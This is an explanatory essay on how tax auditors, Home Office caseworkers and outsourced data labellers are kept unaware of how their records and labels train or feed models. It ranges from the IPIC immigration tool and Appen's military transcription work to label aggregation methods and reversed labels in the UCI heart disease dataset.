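### What the tax auditors knew

The tax agency that withheld risk indicators from its auditors did tell them what each model predicted, such as bankruptcy within six months, and which population it covered, such as businesses with minor problems. The agency wanted auditors to follow the models' outputs, which it believed it could check for bias, rather than their own guesses about how the models worked.

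Those guesses could also spoil the data. Suppose that among 100 businesses, 20 inflate their expenses and another 20 hide rental income, and that auditors have time to check each business for only one of these. If they check half the businesses for each, they will find about 10 cases of each. If they learn that the model relies on expense claims, they may check expenses every time. They will then find all 20 cases of inflated expenses but miss the hidden rent, which is half the fraud. After retraining, the model will rely on expense claims even more. This is the selective labels problem again, even though the auditors open every file.

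Withholding the indicators reduces this risk, but it also stops auditors from recognising their own influence on the scores. If a team spent two years investigating restaurants, restaurants may score highly because the team found so much fraud there. An auditor who could see the indicator might recognise the effect of that campaign and tell the modellers.

An auditor can know a model's target without knowing that the model is trained on her findings, and the interviews don't establish whether these auditors knew. That knowledge matters even for choices that have nothing to do with the model. For example, the worry that auditors might hold back a first case of fraud while more accumulated was about their pay. But until an auditor reports the case, the records understate fraud among businesses of that kind. If she doesn't know that a model is trained on those records, she can't consider how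 waiting affects it.

### Visibility debt

Programmers call shortcuts that save work now but create more later "technical debt". Veale and colleagues apply one form of it, visibility debt, to public records. They trace the idea to two engineering papers, *Searching for Build Debt* (Morgenthaler and colleagues, 2012), about software at Google, and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues, 2015). The second paper describes "undeclared consumers", systems that take a model's output as their input without its owners' knowledge. When the owners improve the model, they may break those systems.

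Veale and colleagues extend the idea of undeclared users from software outputs to the records that people make. Modellers may build on the records of auditors and patrol officers without telling them. This is also a problem for the modellers, because the people who influence their model may not know that it exists. A software team can require others to register before connecting to its system, but an auditor has no comparable control over who uses her findings. It also becomes harder for everyone involved to keep in touch as an agency builds more models on the same records.

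One remedy is for modellers and auditors to talk more, but it is hard to know what to say. Modellers would have to explain which changes in record-keeping affect a model, in terms an auditor could recognise in her own work. She would then have to notice those changes, many of which aren't deliberate. A team's habits can shift without anyone announcing a new policy, and a manager who sees only part of the work may also miss the shift.

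The other remedy, based on the assumption that communication will fail, is to use software to detect sudden shifts in the data, a method called concept drift detection. In the trafficking case, such software might have detected a jump in reports from car washes. It could not have established whether trafficking had increased or police had started looking, because that requires knowing about the tip-off. Veale and colleagues cite reviews that call for combining drift detection with knowledge of the field, but they found few well-developed ways of doing this. Somebody therefore still has to ask the people who made the records.

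### A caseworker's screen at the Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. Most of the ministry's account of the tool comes from a dispute over a freedom of information request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, decided the dispute in November 2024. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office described IPIC as a set of business rules, each of which includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends an immigration action to consider next. Managers can narrow the results to suit current priorities, and the tool lists the remaining cases in order of priority.

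A caseworker then accepts a recommendation if the action seems appropriate and rejects it if not. To start an accepted action, the caseworker must still enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also told the ICO that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for how many they accept or reject.

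The campaign group Privacy International drew different conclusions from the training materials the Home Office had released. Its *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) points out that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, so rejecting takes more work. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection, so a mistaken acceptance is harder to undo. The group argues that officials with backlogs and demanding targets will be tempted to accept whatever the tool recommends.

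The Home Office's statements to the ICO and Privacy International's account are compatible. A department can press staff to get through many cases, which favours whichever choice is quicker, without setting a target for the share of recommendations they accept. Acceptance rates and the time caseworkers spend on each recommendation would help to show how closely they scrutinise the recommendations, but neither account gives these figures.

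The rule about explanations also affects what the department can learn later. Unlike the benefits office's log, IPIC collects officials' reasons for rejections. An analyst could read a hundred explanations and discover that one of IPIC's rules often picks out people whose circumstances have changed. Acceptances are as ambiguous as in the benefits office. Asking officials to explain a random sample of acceptances would help, but would add some work.

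### What "not trained" leaves open

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC "is not trained", and the regulator accepted this. Caseworkers' rejections could still affect the rules if the people who write them consult the rejections before making changes. The Home Office said it checks a random sample of data from a feature or business rule in a yearly review. It also does "strategic performance analysis" to improve workflow and inform policy and guidance, but it refused to give details. Rejections would be an obvious thing to analyse, but the department has not said whether it does so.

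A record can also affect someone other than its subject through a tool that only looks records up. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, IPIC uses "associations data", which link a person to others who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. An official's record about one man may therefore influence what IPIC recommends for someone he knows. The tool also uses information such as detention details, some of which officials may have collected for different purposes. IPIC could be an undeclared user, in Veale and colleagues' sense, of the data those officials entered.

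A caseworker who has to type an explanation can probably guess that the department stores it. She may not know who will read it or whether it could lead to a change in the rules. There is no retrained model to compare with an old one, so finding out what difference her explanation made would mean checking whether a rule changed after many similar rejections. The Home Office has released only redacted versions of its user guides, so caseworkers may know more than outsiders can establish.

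### The complaint of August 2025

Privacy International filed a data protection complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether migrants on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International says reviewers can only accept or reject the second tool's recommendations, and that a "harm score" the tool calculates sets the minimum time before a person can move to a device that isn't fitted to the body.

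The legal claims in Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* include a failure to tell migrants how the Home Office uses their data, the reuse of data for incompatible purposes, and human review so weak that some decisions may count in law as fully automated. The group has asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through both tools, or at least to comply with the law. Its evidence includes separate IPIC manuals for caseworkers and managers, listed among the annexes in Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

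The Home Office's statements about human review and targets come from the earlier dispute, so they aren't a reply to this complaint. In that dispute, the ICO ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, but it didn't settle the data protection questions. The two sides had also disagreed about what IPIC does. Privacy International reads the training materials as showing that the tool makes recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the scheme under which EU citizens apply to stay in Britain. The Home Office told the requester that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should progress, never whether to grant an application or bail, and the ICO accepted this description.

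The complaint appears to be unresolved. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the claims, but did not quote the regulator. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the case gave no outcome.

### Gaming, confidentiality and workload

The Home Office's main reason for secrecy is that migrants would use the information to avoid enforcement. It told the ICO that people who knew how it filters cases could get their own cases ranked as low priority, and that the documents might reveal planned operations. The requester replied that people would also need to know how much weight each factor carries and have some control over those factors. Privacy International likewise argued that knowing which kinds of decision the system makes recommendations about would not be enough to game it. The ICO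 found that harm was likely, partly because of examples it had to keep confidential.

The Home Office's argument about gaming is more convincing as a reason to withhold the filters than to withhold a general list of the decisions involved. One tax agency in Veale and colleagues' study made roughly the same distinction. It was willing to publish the sectors and sizes of business that it modelled for fraud, but not the model's weights. In any case, the argument is about disclosure to the public. Caseworkers already use the tool and its guides, so the risk of gaming by migrants is no reason to keep caseworkers from knowing what happens to their rejections.

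The risk that staff will game the system is a better reason for withholding information from operators. The auditors' case shows how knowledge of the indicators could distort an investigation. Auditors who know that their findings feed the model could also begin to record cases in ways meant to influence the work it sends them next year. Experiments have tested how people behave when they know that their choices train a system. An agency can limit the risk by telling auditors that it reuses their findings but waiting until an investigation is over to discuss particular indicators with them.

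Confidentiality also hurts operators, because complaints are one way they learn about their mistakes. Taxpayers rang their agency to complain when a new model flagged their deductions, but Privacy International says that people subject to IPIC received no information about how the tool was used in their cases. A migrant who doesn't know that IPIC recommended an action can't ask the caseworker why they accepted the recommendation. Getting past official secrecy is also slow. The requester in the ICO case wrote to the Home Office in October 2023 and received redacted user guides a year later, after the regulator had formally demanded that the department respond.

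The third reason is workload, which constrains both modellers and officers. A modeller told Veale and colleagues about being called "the single point of failure for the entire force" by a manager. Someone in that position has little time to brief every officer, and officers may not have time to listen. The lead of one national policing project found it hard to discuss fairness with officers because they were concentrating on where they might catch someone. That force did invite journalists twice a year to see how its algorithms worked.

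Telling operators how their decisions are used takes less work than telling them what difference those decisions made. The Home Office could explain what it does with caseworkers' rejections in a sentence or two of the IPIC training guide. To tell caseworkers what difference their rejections made, an analyst would have to compare the rules and recommendations before and after every rule change.

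## What labellers are told about the purpose of their work

The officer in the benefits office works for the organisation that reuses her decisions, and she could in principle ask its data team about them. The labellers who sort claimants' documents work for an outside firm, which may be a subcontractor of another firm. By the time the request "help us find fraudulent claims" reaches them, it may have become "choose the category that best describes this page".

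### From the client to the labeller

Suppose the benefits office orders its fraud model from a software company. The software company hires a labelling vendor, and the vendor posts the work on an online platform. Each one passes on what the next needs to do the job, and something drops out each time:

| Handover | What gets through | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office to software company | The purpose and a set of past claims | What happens to claimants with high scores |
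| Software company to vendor | Scanned pages, categories, a deadline | The benefits office's name and the link to fraud |
| Vendor to platform | A project nickname, instructions, a rate of pay | The software company's name and its product |
| Platform to labeller | One page at a time | The rest of the claim and the person who made it |

A labeller who asks what the pages are for may get no answer, even if nobody in this chain is lying. The vendor's project manager may not know, because the software company never told him. He is at what researchers call the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a company cannot see who uses its work.

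Some vendors are outsourcing firms that employ people in offices. Others run crowdwork platforms, where independent contractors are paid by the task. The supply chain can have more layers. GlobalLogic, a contractor on Google's AI projects, employs some workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the US union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, reports that some contracts also pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens.

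In March 2026 SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, published a map of these links. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* draws on public sources such as news reports, union statements and company publications. She found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon appeared to have 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva also cites a count of almost 500 companies collecting and labelling data. Arends credits that figure to SOMO, but it comes from Crunchbase, a business database.

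Silva acknowledges that a list from public sources is probably incomplete. It also links companies only to each other and doesn't show who ordered which task. According to *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026), Appen, one of the largest vendors, supplies all five technology firms except Google. An Appen labeller who consulted the map would find four possible clients but couldn't rule out others outside the five, and she still wouldn't know the purpose of her task.

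Before publication, SOMO contacted the five firms and two large vendors, Appen and Scale AI. Silva quotes replies from three of these companies. Amazon pointed to its standards for suppliers, Appen described its pay rates and wellness services, and Scale AI defended its treatment of contractors without confirming that it works for Amazon. None of the quoted replies addresses what workers learn about their tasks. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta had refused to disclose which labelling services they used.

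### Nicknames, small tasks and confidentiality agreements

A nickname lets a vendor advertise a project without naming the client or the product. Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" on the platform of Telus, a Canadian company, which offered Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. The project may have been for software that spots faked footage, but workers, like us, could only guess that from the name. The client's identity sometimes gets out anyway. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes project documents that anyone with the link could open, some of which still carried Google's branding.

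When a task is very small, labellers can't tell what it is for, even if nobody sets out to hide the purpose. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) looked at jobs on Toloka, a crowdwork platform. In one, for the Russian facial recognition company NTechLab, workers were asked to draw boxes around "human bodies" in a security-camera still of a girls' dance class. They would draw the same boxes whether the software was meant to count customers in a shop or pick a protester out of a crowd.

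The reporters knew this because a quirk of the platform let them see which company had commissioned each task. Yet five African freelancers who had worked on Toloka told the newspaper The Continent that they didn't know what their work was used for, and one said nobody had told them who the clients were. Both accounts may be accurate, since a worker hurrying through boxes at a few cents each has little reason to look up an unfamiliar company name, and wouldn't have learned about facial recognition from the name alone.

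Workers could learn more by comparing notes. If a hundred people each transcribe two minutes of the same meeting, they might work out together where the recording came from, but confidentiality rules discourage this. Dias reports that Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information in groups or chats outside the company's channels. According to Silva, Amazon recommends labelling vendors to its cloud customers and checks whether those vendors' employees sign confidentiality agreements.

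Few outsiders have read such agreements. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained two for *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, along with the employment papers of four workers. They did so by helping former staff of the outsourcing firms Sama and Teleperformance request their own data under EU law. Most of these workers were content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Platforms also use such decisions to train software that detects harmful posts, so a moderator is often a labeller too.

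The papers show how little a worker might learn about the job when hired. Teleperformance hired two of the workers as customer service representatives. One of them was told when hired that he would only translate text, but he then worked as a moderator. Sama gave another worker a job description that never used the words "content moderation".

Sama's agreements define confidential information to include facts about employees and the company's operations. Workers must keep this information confidential for five years after their contract ends, and the company can seek a court order against anyone who doesn't. Neither of the two workers received a copy of the agreement when hired. When one first asked for a copy, the one he or she received lacked the page containing the five-year term and the clause about court orders. This evidence covers two people at one firm, and Tighanimine and colleagues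 do not claim that it represents the industry.

This kind of agreement restricts what a worker may tell others, but it doesn't forbid her to ask her manager what the labels are for. Still, a worker who can't check what she signed may reasonably wonder whether asking is safe.

### Appen and the US military

Appen, a company founded in Sydney, sells recordings, transcripts and other data used to teach computers languages. In February 2026 the Bureau published an investigation of Appen's military work, also available in full as the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). Reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. Appen also supplied language data for a "tactical language interpreter" under three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017, worth $287,500 in total. One subcontract mentions the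 Rivet Joint, an aircraft that intercepts communications.

Two other contracts mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of telephone conversations and transcripts for building speech recognition. The other was for an Air Force research project on "speech and audio exploitation". The reporters found nothing connecting either contract to the Rivet Joint.

Hassan, a Somali transcriber, said Appen gave workers instructions for each task but never said where the data would go. Ismail, another Somali transcriber (not his real name), worked for the company at various times between 2015 and 2018, while he lived in Kakuma, a refugee camp in north-west Kenya. He transcribed and translated recordings. One might be two minutes of somebody in a market, and the next a stranger complaining about security in the city. The platform hid even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends couldn't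 work out why anyone would record a meeting and pay to have it typed out.

Their managers did not always know much more. The reporters interviewed nine former Appen managers, who all said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. One of them, Will, ran teams of Somali transcribers. He understood the technical aims and knew that some clients were military agencies, but he did not always know why they wanted the data. On one project he felt that he was "part of a war somewhere" and could get no further answers.

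Appen did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment. Britain's Ministry of Defence, which also flies Rivet Joints, declined to comment on the contracts. The reporters sent freedom of information requests to several US military units. Most did not answer or said they had no relevant records, and one returned 720 blacked-out pages.

The investigation shows that Ismail's or Hassan's transcripts may have gone to the military, but neither the workers nor a team of reporters could find out whether they had. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026), an essay that appeared three days later, goes further than this evidence by treating it as established that countless Appen workers had unknowingly worked for the US military.

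Appen built up a catalogue of datasets and sold from it, so a military buyer could have bought a transcript long after Ismail finished it. Nobody could have told him about that sale in advance. But Appen had held military contracts since 2005, and it could have told him that its buyers included armed forces. A transcript becomes even harder to trace when a dataset builder merges it with others.

### Border crossings on GeoHIVE

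Kauffman's essay is mostly about her own work. She joined Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the oldest crowdwork platforms, in 2015, when she was ill and needed to earn money from home. She had studied geology and was pleased to find a requester called GeoHIVE that asked people to mark things on satellite and aerial images. She looked for whales and nesting cranes. When she marked tortoises, she knew she was looking at the Galápagos Islands.

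Several years later, Kauffman worked on a GeoHIVE task that involved marking border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. She saw nothing on the screen about which border it was or why anyone wanted the crossings marked. A set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. She tried to believe that the marks would help someone deliver water or plan a road, but after a few sets she concluded that they would probably help someone catch people, and she stopped doing the task.

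Kauffman looked into the company only after that. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar, a satellite imagery firm whose intelligence division is now called Vantor. Maxar had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. She does not report any reply from the company, and she never learned who had ordered the border task.

Maxar had described this kind of work publicly in *The Power of a Human Network*, a post on its website about a campaign for a customer who wanted to identify smuggling and human trafficking. GeoHIVE's workers tagged every road and tyre track that crossed Algeria's borders with Tunisia, Libya and Mali, and found 2,315 tracks in less than three hours. The task closely resembles Kauffman's, though there is no evidence that it was the same one. A later Maxar post, *The Rise of the Hive*, names the US Department of Defense and the Canadian Wildlife Service among GeoHIVE's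 customers, which would account for the tyre tracks and some of the animals.

Kauffman could have found out GeoHIVE's general line of business from the start, but she had no reason to look until the targets changed. She also could not have learned from public information how a particular label would be used. In the Algerian campaign, the customer wanted the labels themselves. In other campaigns, Maxar used workers' labels to train software that recognises ships, aircraft and trucks. Labelling for a one-off search can look the same to the worker as labelling to train software that will run searches for years.

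### What other labellers know

Some labellers know the client, the product and the reason for their task. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and has him rank both sets of results. Another worker knew they were training a model to do a recruiter's job. People who rate a chatbot or a search engine can see the product, but people who label satellite images can't, and one such worker in the same survey asked what the images were for.

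The survey covered 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, with longer interviews of 15 of them. More than half (54%) were concerned about AI and surveillance, but the published results include no figure for how many knew the purpose of their own tasks.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) reports on a questionnaire of African data workers. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 40 complained of unclear job expectations, which could mean unclear quotas as easily as an unclear purpose. The answers about secrecy were clearer, with 42 citing strict confidentiality agreements as a problem and 52 fearing reprisals for speaking up. Most respondents were former content moderators in Kenya, and a union distributed the questionnaire, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

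It can be unsafe for labellers to talk about their work even when they know the client. Grace, a Kenyan who trained AI systems for Meta through Sama, worked in Meta's own software. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate footage. Grace told Arends that a search for the leaker began soon afterwards, with a warning that "we are going to deal with you". In April, after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies. Grace says staff heard that the newspaper story was the reason. Meta and Sama did not reply to Arends's questions.

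Labellers can also find it hard to refuse work they dislike. In the American survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, such as violent videos. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. A Telus worker said opting out might leave no tasks to do. The forms show that vendors can warn workers about what they will see, but a similar warning about what the labels are for would help only those who could afford to turn the work down.

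Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the Bureau's reporters that companies should disclose whom the work is for and why. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that her association is also campaigning against harsh confidentiality agreements. *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (Equidem, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 200 delivery riders and data workers, calls for a ban on agreements that silence complaints of abuse. Such a ban would let labellers share what they know with each other, but clients could still withhold the purpose of the work.

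### Do the reasons for secrecy cover the purpose?

A client has good reason to withhold its name, its plans and the faults it is trying to fix. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Google moved to end its work with the vendor, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy and data. The documents that Scale AI left open included manuals for labellers on the weaknesses of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as its trouble with complex questions. But a client could still tell labellers that their ratings will improve a chatbot, or that the boxes they draw will train software to identify people on camera. Rivals would learn very little from that, unless the market is so small that the purpose would identify the client.

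Security is a stronger reason. An air force may not want anyone to know which dialects it is collecting, and labelling the only Somali project on a platform "military" would reveal that. Kauffman accepts that some work is classified, and proposes letting workers opt out of all weapons and surveillance projects when they join a platform. Platforms already ask whether workers own an iPhone and use the answers to decide which tasks to offer them. Workers who opted out would never see the military projects, so the platform wouldn't need to identify them to anybody. If a vendor sells the data from a catalogue, though, opting out would be meaningful only if it also applied to later sales.

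Secrecy can also put workers at risk. If a transcriber in a refugee camp is helping one side in a war, people on the other side might punish him whether or not he knew. He can't weigh that danger if nobody has told him what his work is for.

A client that wants to avoid biased labels also has a reason to withhold even the general purpose. If the benefits office's labellers knew that their categories fed a fraud score, some might stop marking pages as "inconsistent" out of sympathy for claimants, and others might become more suspicious. An opt-out could also shift the labels, since those who stayed might judge differently from those who left. But keeping labellers uninformed doesn't necessarily make their labels neutral. If the office's labellers had known how marking a creased page "inconsistent" could affect a claimant, one of them might have asked for a better category. A client that needs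 uninformed judgements could explain the purpose after a batch is finished, so that labellers who objected could refuse the next batch, though not the one they had just done.

Clients may also withhold the purpose because people who know it may turn the work down, as Kauffman did, though clients are less likely to give this reason. Appen needed Somali speakers because so little Somali data existed, and some of those it found had fled a war in which US forces were fighting. A client with this worry can't solve it by disclosing the general purpose and keeping only its name secret, because workers would object to the general purpose.

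## How building a dataset removes the record of earlier choices

A labeller at the outside firm looks at a creased tenancy agreement, hesitates, and marks it "inconsistent". Four colleagues label the same page, and two of them disagree with her. The firm combines the five answers, deletes some troublesome pages, adds a batch from another project and delivers a table with one row per page. The benefits office can train a model on that table, but nobody there can tell from it that she hesitated, that the vote was close or that the firm deleted pages.

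### Categories, instructions and labels

The client or a dataset builder usually chooses the categories before any labeller sees a page. The finished dataset doesn't list the categories they rejected. If somebody at the software company proposed "damaged but readable" and a manager dropped it to save time, later users won't know it was an option.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complicated idea to fit convenient data, even if the data represent it badly. A benefits office that treated untidy paperwork as a measure of dishonesty would be doing this. The column would be headed "inconsistent", and a later user might not realise that the word covered both the untidy paperwork and the office's assumption that it indicated dishonesty.

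Somebody also has to decide how much material each label covers. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelling and interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on labelling projects. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes of women. People in court interrupt each other, which made it hard to label sentence by sentence, so the team labelled whole exchanges and expected its labellers to agree more often. But three references to a woman wanting sex in one exchange now counted as one, and the labels alone don't show the repetition. The interviewee knew this mattered, because a claim affects listeners more when they hear it five times than when they hear it once.

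The requester then writes instructions, and labellers fill the gaps. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, points out that nobody records many of the small decisions workers make, such as how to crop an image or label a near miss. If the instructions aren't kept with the data either, a user can't tell whether labellers thought creased pages were suspicious or had no better category for them. Labellers may then get the blame. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced labelling in India, describes how claims that models are neutral shift responsibility for bias onto the "subjectivities" of labellers.

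A label may not be the labeller's own opinion. Munir and colleagues describe workers who fear losing their pay and so guess what the requester wants. In other projects, a model suggests a label and the worker confirms or changes it. Workers tend to confirm plausible suggestions because disagreeing takes more effort. Unless the vendor also keeps the model's suggestion, nobody can tell from the file whether a person chose the label or only confirmed it.

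### Five labellers and one stored label

Suppose five labellers independently mark each page "consistent" or "inconsistent", and the vendor keeps the majority's answer. A 3 to 2 vote and a 5 to 0 vote go into the file as the same label. How often each split occurs depends on *p*, the probability that a labeller picks a given category:

| Vote | Share of pages if *p* = 0.5 | Share of pages if *p* = 0.9 |
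|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 6% | 59% |
| 4 to 1 | 31% | 33% |
| 3 to 2 | 63% | 8% |

If the labellers are in effect choosing at random, most of the labels are decided by a single vote, but the file looks just as definite as one from labellers who nearly always agree.

One labeller's vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly. Four people can split two against two in six ways, so the probability is:

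6 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

This gives 37.5% when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.9% when *p* is 0.9. If a labeller later saw that the stored label differed from hers, she would know that at least three colleagues had outvoted her and that her vote had made no difference. If it matched hers, she couldn't tell whether her vote had decided the result.

The low figure is a problem when one labeller knows something the others don't. One of the five might have grown up in a town where landlords give tenants a handwritten rent book. She would mark rent books "consistent", while each of her colleagues would have a 90% chance of marking each one "inconsistent". Over 100 rent books, her knowledge would change about five labels.

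A close vote can have several causes, and Harvey and colleagues argue that each needs its own remedy. Their five sources of labelling problems would look like this in the benefits office:

| Source | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired labeller overlooks a date | Feedback or retraining |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't mention creases | Clearer instructions |
| Impossibility | The scan has cut off the rent | A new scan, or dropping the page |
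| Subjectivity | Labellers disagree about how tidy an honest person's papers should be | Clearer instructions or new categories |
| Identity | A worker used a chatbot when the client wanted human judgement | Removing that worker's labels |

Managers often skip this diagnosis. Harvey and colleagues cite 2025 research by Zhang and others, which found that managers commonly treat all low agreement between labellers as error, reject many labellers' work and refuse to pay them. These responses don't fix unclear instructions.

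Asking the same person to label the same page again some weeks later can help separate a settled opinion from a slip. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language software, only 56 reported such a check, according to a 2025 count that Harvey and colleagues cite. A vendor that keeps only the majority's answer can't run this check later, because it no longer has a record of what each person said the first time.

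Harvey and colleagues recommend that teams treat labelling as measurement. A team would define the concept, design a way to measure it, apply it to each item, and check reliability (whether repeating the measurement gives the same answer) and validity (whether the answer is right). Agreement among labellers is a form of reliability, and five labellers who misread the instructions in the same way will all agree on the wrong label. Most of the interviewees knew that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, but they felt they had to report it for others to accept their data. Interviews with ten researchers can't show how common this is in industry, though the literature review found the same reliance on agreement.

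### Weighting labellers by reliability

A vendor can give more weight to votes from labellers who seem more accurate, but accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patients' records, where observers may record different answers and the true one is unknown.

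Developers now use the method for crowdwork. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for the platform's version, sets out two steps that alternate:

1. Use the labellers' answers and their estimated error rates to calculate how likely each possible true label is for each page.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate every labeller's error rates again.

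Each category has its own error rates, so the method can allow for someone who rarely misses an inconsistent page but often mislabels consistent ones.

Weighting votes by accuracy can reverse a majority vote. Suppose two labellers are right 95% of the time and the other three 60% of the time, whichever category is correct, and both categories are equally common. A vote from a labeller who is right with probability *a* multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 19 for the better labellers and 1.5 for the others. If the two better labellers say "consistent" and the other three say "inconsistent", the odds are 19 × 19 to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 107 to 1, in favour of "consistent".

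The method can pick out good labellers without an answer key because they tend to agree with each other, while careless ones make scattered mistakes. It fails when most labellers make the same mistake. Suppose four labellers mark 40 pages "inconsistent", including 10 rent books that are in order. The fifth knows about rent books and marks those 10 "consistent", but otherwise agrees with her colleagues. The method will estimate that she misses 25% of inconsistent pages and that the others miss none. When she next marks a page "consistent", her vote will count for less than a colleague's.

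So weighting can stop careless colleagues from outvoting an informed minority, but it penalises that minority when its colleagues share a misconception. Singh and colleagues' capability scores for clinicians have the same weakness. Munir and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which statistical models treat people with different perspectives as faulty instruments. The criticism is strongest for questions such as whether a joke is offensive, and weaker for questions such as whether a page is a bank statement, where a lone dissenter has probably made a mistake.

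Weighted labels are also harder to check. Anyone who has the five votes can recount a majority, but reproducing a weighted result also requires the error rates that the vendor used.

### Filtering and merging

Next, a dataset builder removes data that look unreliable. She can delete every label on a troublesome page or from a troublesome labeller. If she removes anyone whose estimated error rate exceeds 20%, she loses the labeller who recognised rent books, along with all that labeller's work on bank statements and payslips. Deleted rows leave no gap in a table, so later users won't notice the deletions unless the builder keeps a log.

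Deletions don't affect all groups equally. In work that Munir and colleagues cite, researchers excluded minorities from 42% of experiments while preparing the data, because they dropped categories with few people in them. Other studies they cite found that automated quality filters disproportionately removed LGBTQ+ people and older women. Someone who receives the filtered data might conclude that the original data included hardly anyone from these groups.

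Merging datasets can obscure what their labels meant. One office may use "inconsistent" for a page with crossings-out, and another for two documents that contradict each other. When someone combines the two files, both meanings end up in one column, often without a note of which office supplied each row. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees struggled to reuse labelled data, sometimes even data they had helped to create. Harvey and colleagues also cite a 2020 review of text collections labelled for negation. It found that a third had no labelling guidelines and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones, so researchers couldn't combine the collections.

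### Reversed labels in a heart disease dataset

People can keep using a dataset after everyone has forgotten how it was made. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) examined records of heart patients that four medical centres collected in the 1980s. The University of California, Irvine, distributes the records, and students and researchers worldwide use them to practise machine learning. One column gives the type of chest pain as a number. According to the documentation, 1 means typical angina, the classic chest pain of heart disease, and 4 means no symptoms.

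Under the documented labels, the data contradict basic cardiology. At the Cleveland site, 72.9% of patients "without symptoms" had coronary artery disease, against 30.4% of those with "typical angina". Pattabhi argues that the patients' data are fine but the documentation lists the categories in reverse. For three of the sites, the archive still holds raw records of the three features that define typical angina, and between 93% and 96% of patients with code 4 at those sites had all three. The raw Cleveland file is corrupted, so he compared the data with tables in the original study. Of 16 published percentages, none matched under the documented labels and 15 matched when the order was reversed.

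The mistake dates from 1990 or earlier, since a file from that year already contains it. It has spread to two popular copies on Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, which have the wrong labels written out in words and about 400,000 downloads between them. Another copy has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients, and reverses the column that shows who had the disease. A separate dataset called Statlog consists of 270 of the Cleveland patients, so anyone who merged it with the Cleveland file would count them twice.

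To see whether researchers had noticed the error, Pattabhi drew a random sample of 150 search results for papers that used these data and a popular technique for explaining models' predictions. He could read 124 of the papers, and none identified the error. Of the 124, 32 said whether a named type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk. In 25 of the 32, the claim was inconsistent with the corrected labels, and he attributes 22 of these inconsistencies to the documentation. Nine of those 22 papers offered a medical explanation for the backwards result.

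Swapping the names of the categories barely changes an ordinary model's accuracy, because the model learns from the codes. Language models process the words, so the names can affect their predictions. Pattabhi gave three small language models each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Correcting the labels raised one model's score from 0.46 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The gain was much smaller when he supplied all 13 facts about each patient. This is one author's preprint, but his two checks on the labels use separate evidence, and he has released his code. He could correct the labels only because the archive had kept most of the raw records and the Cleveland doctors had published detailed tables.

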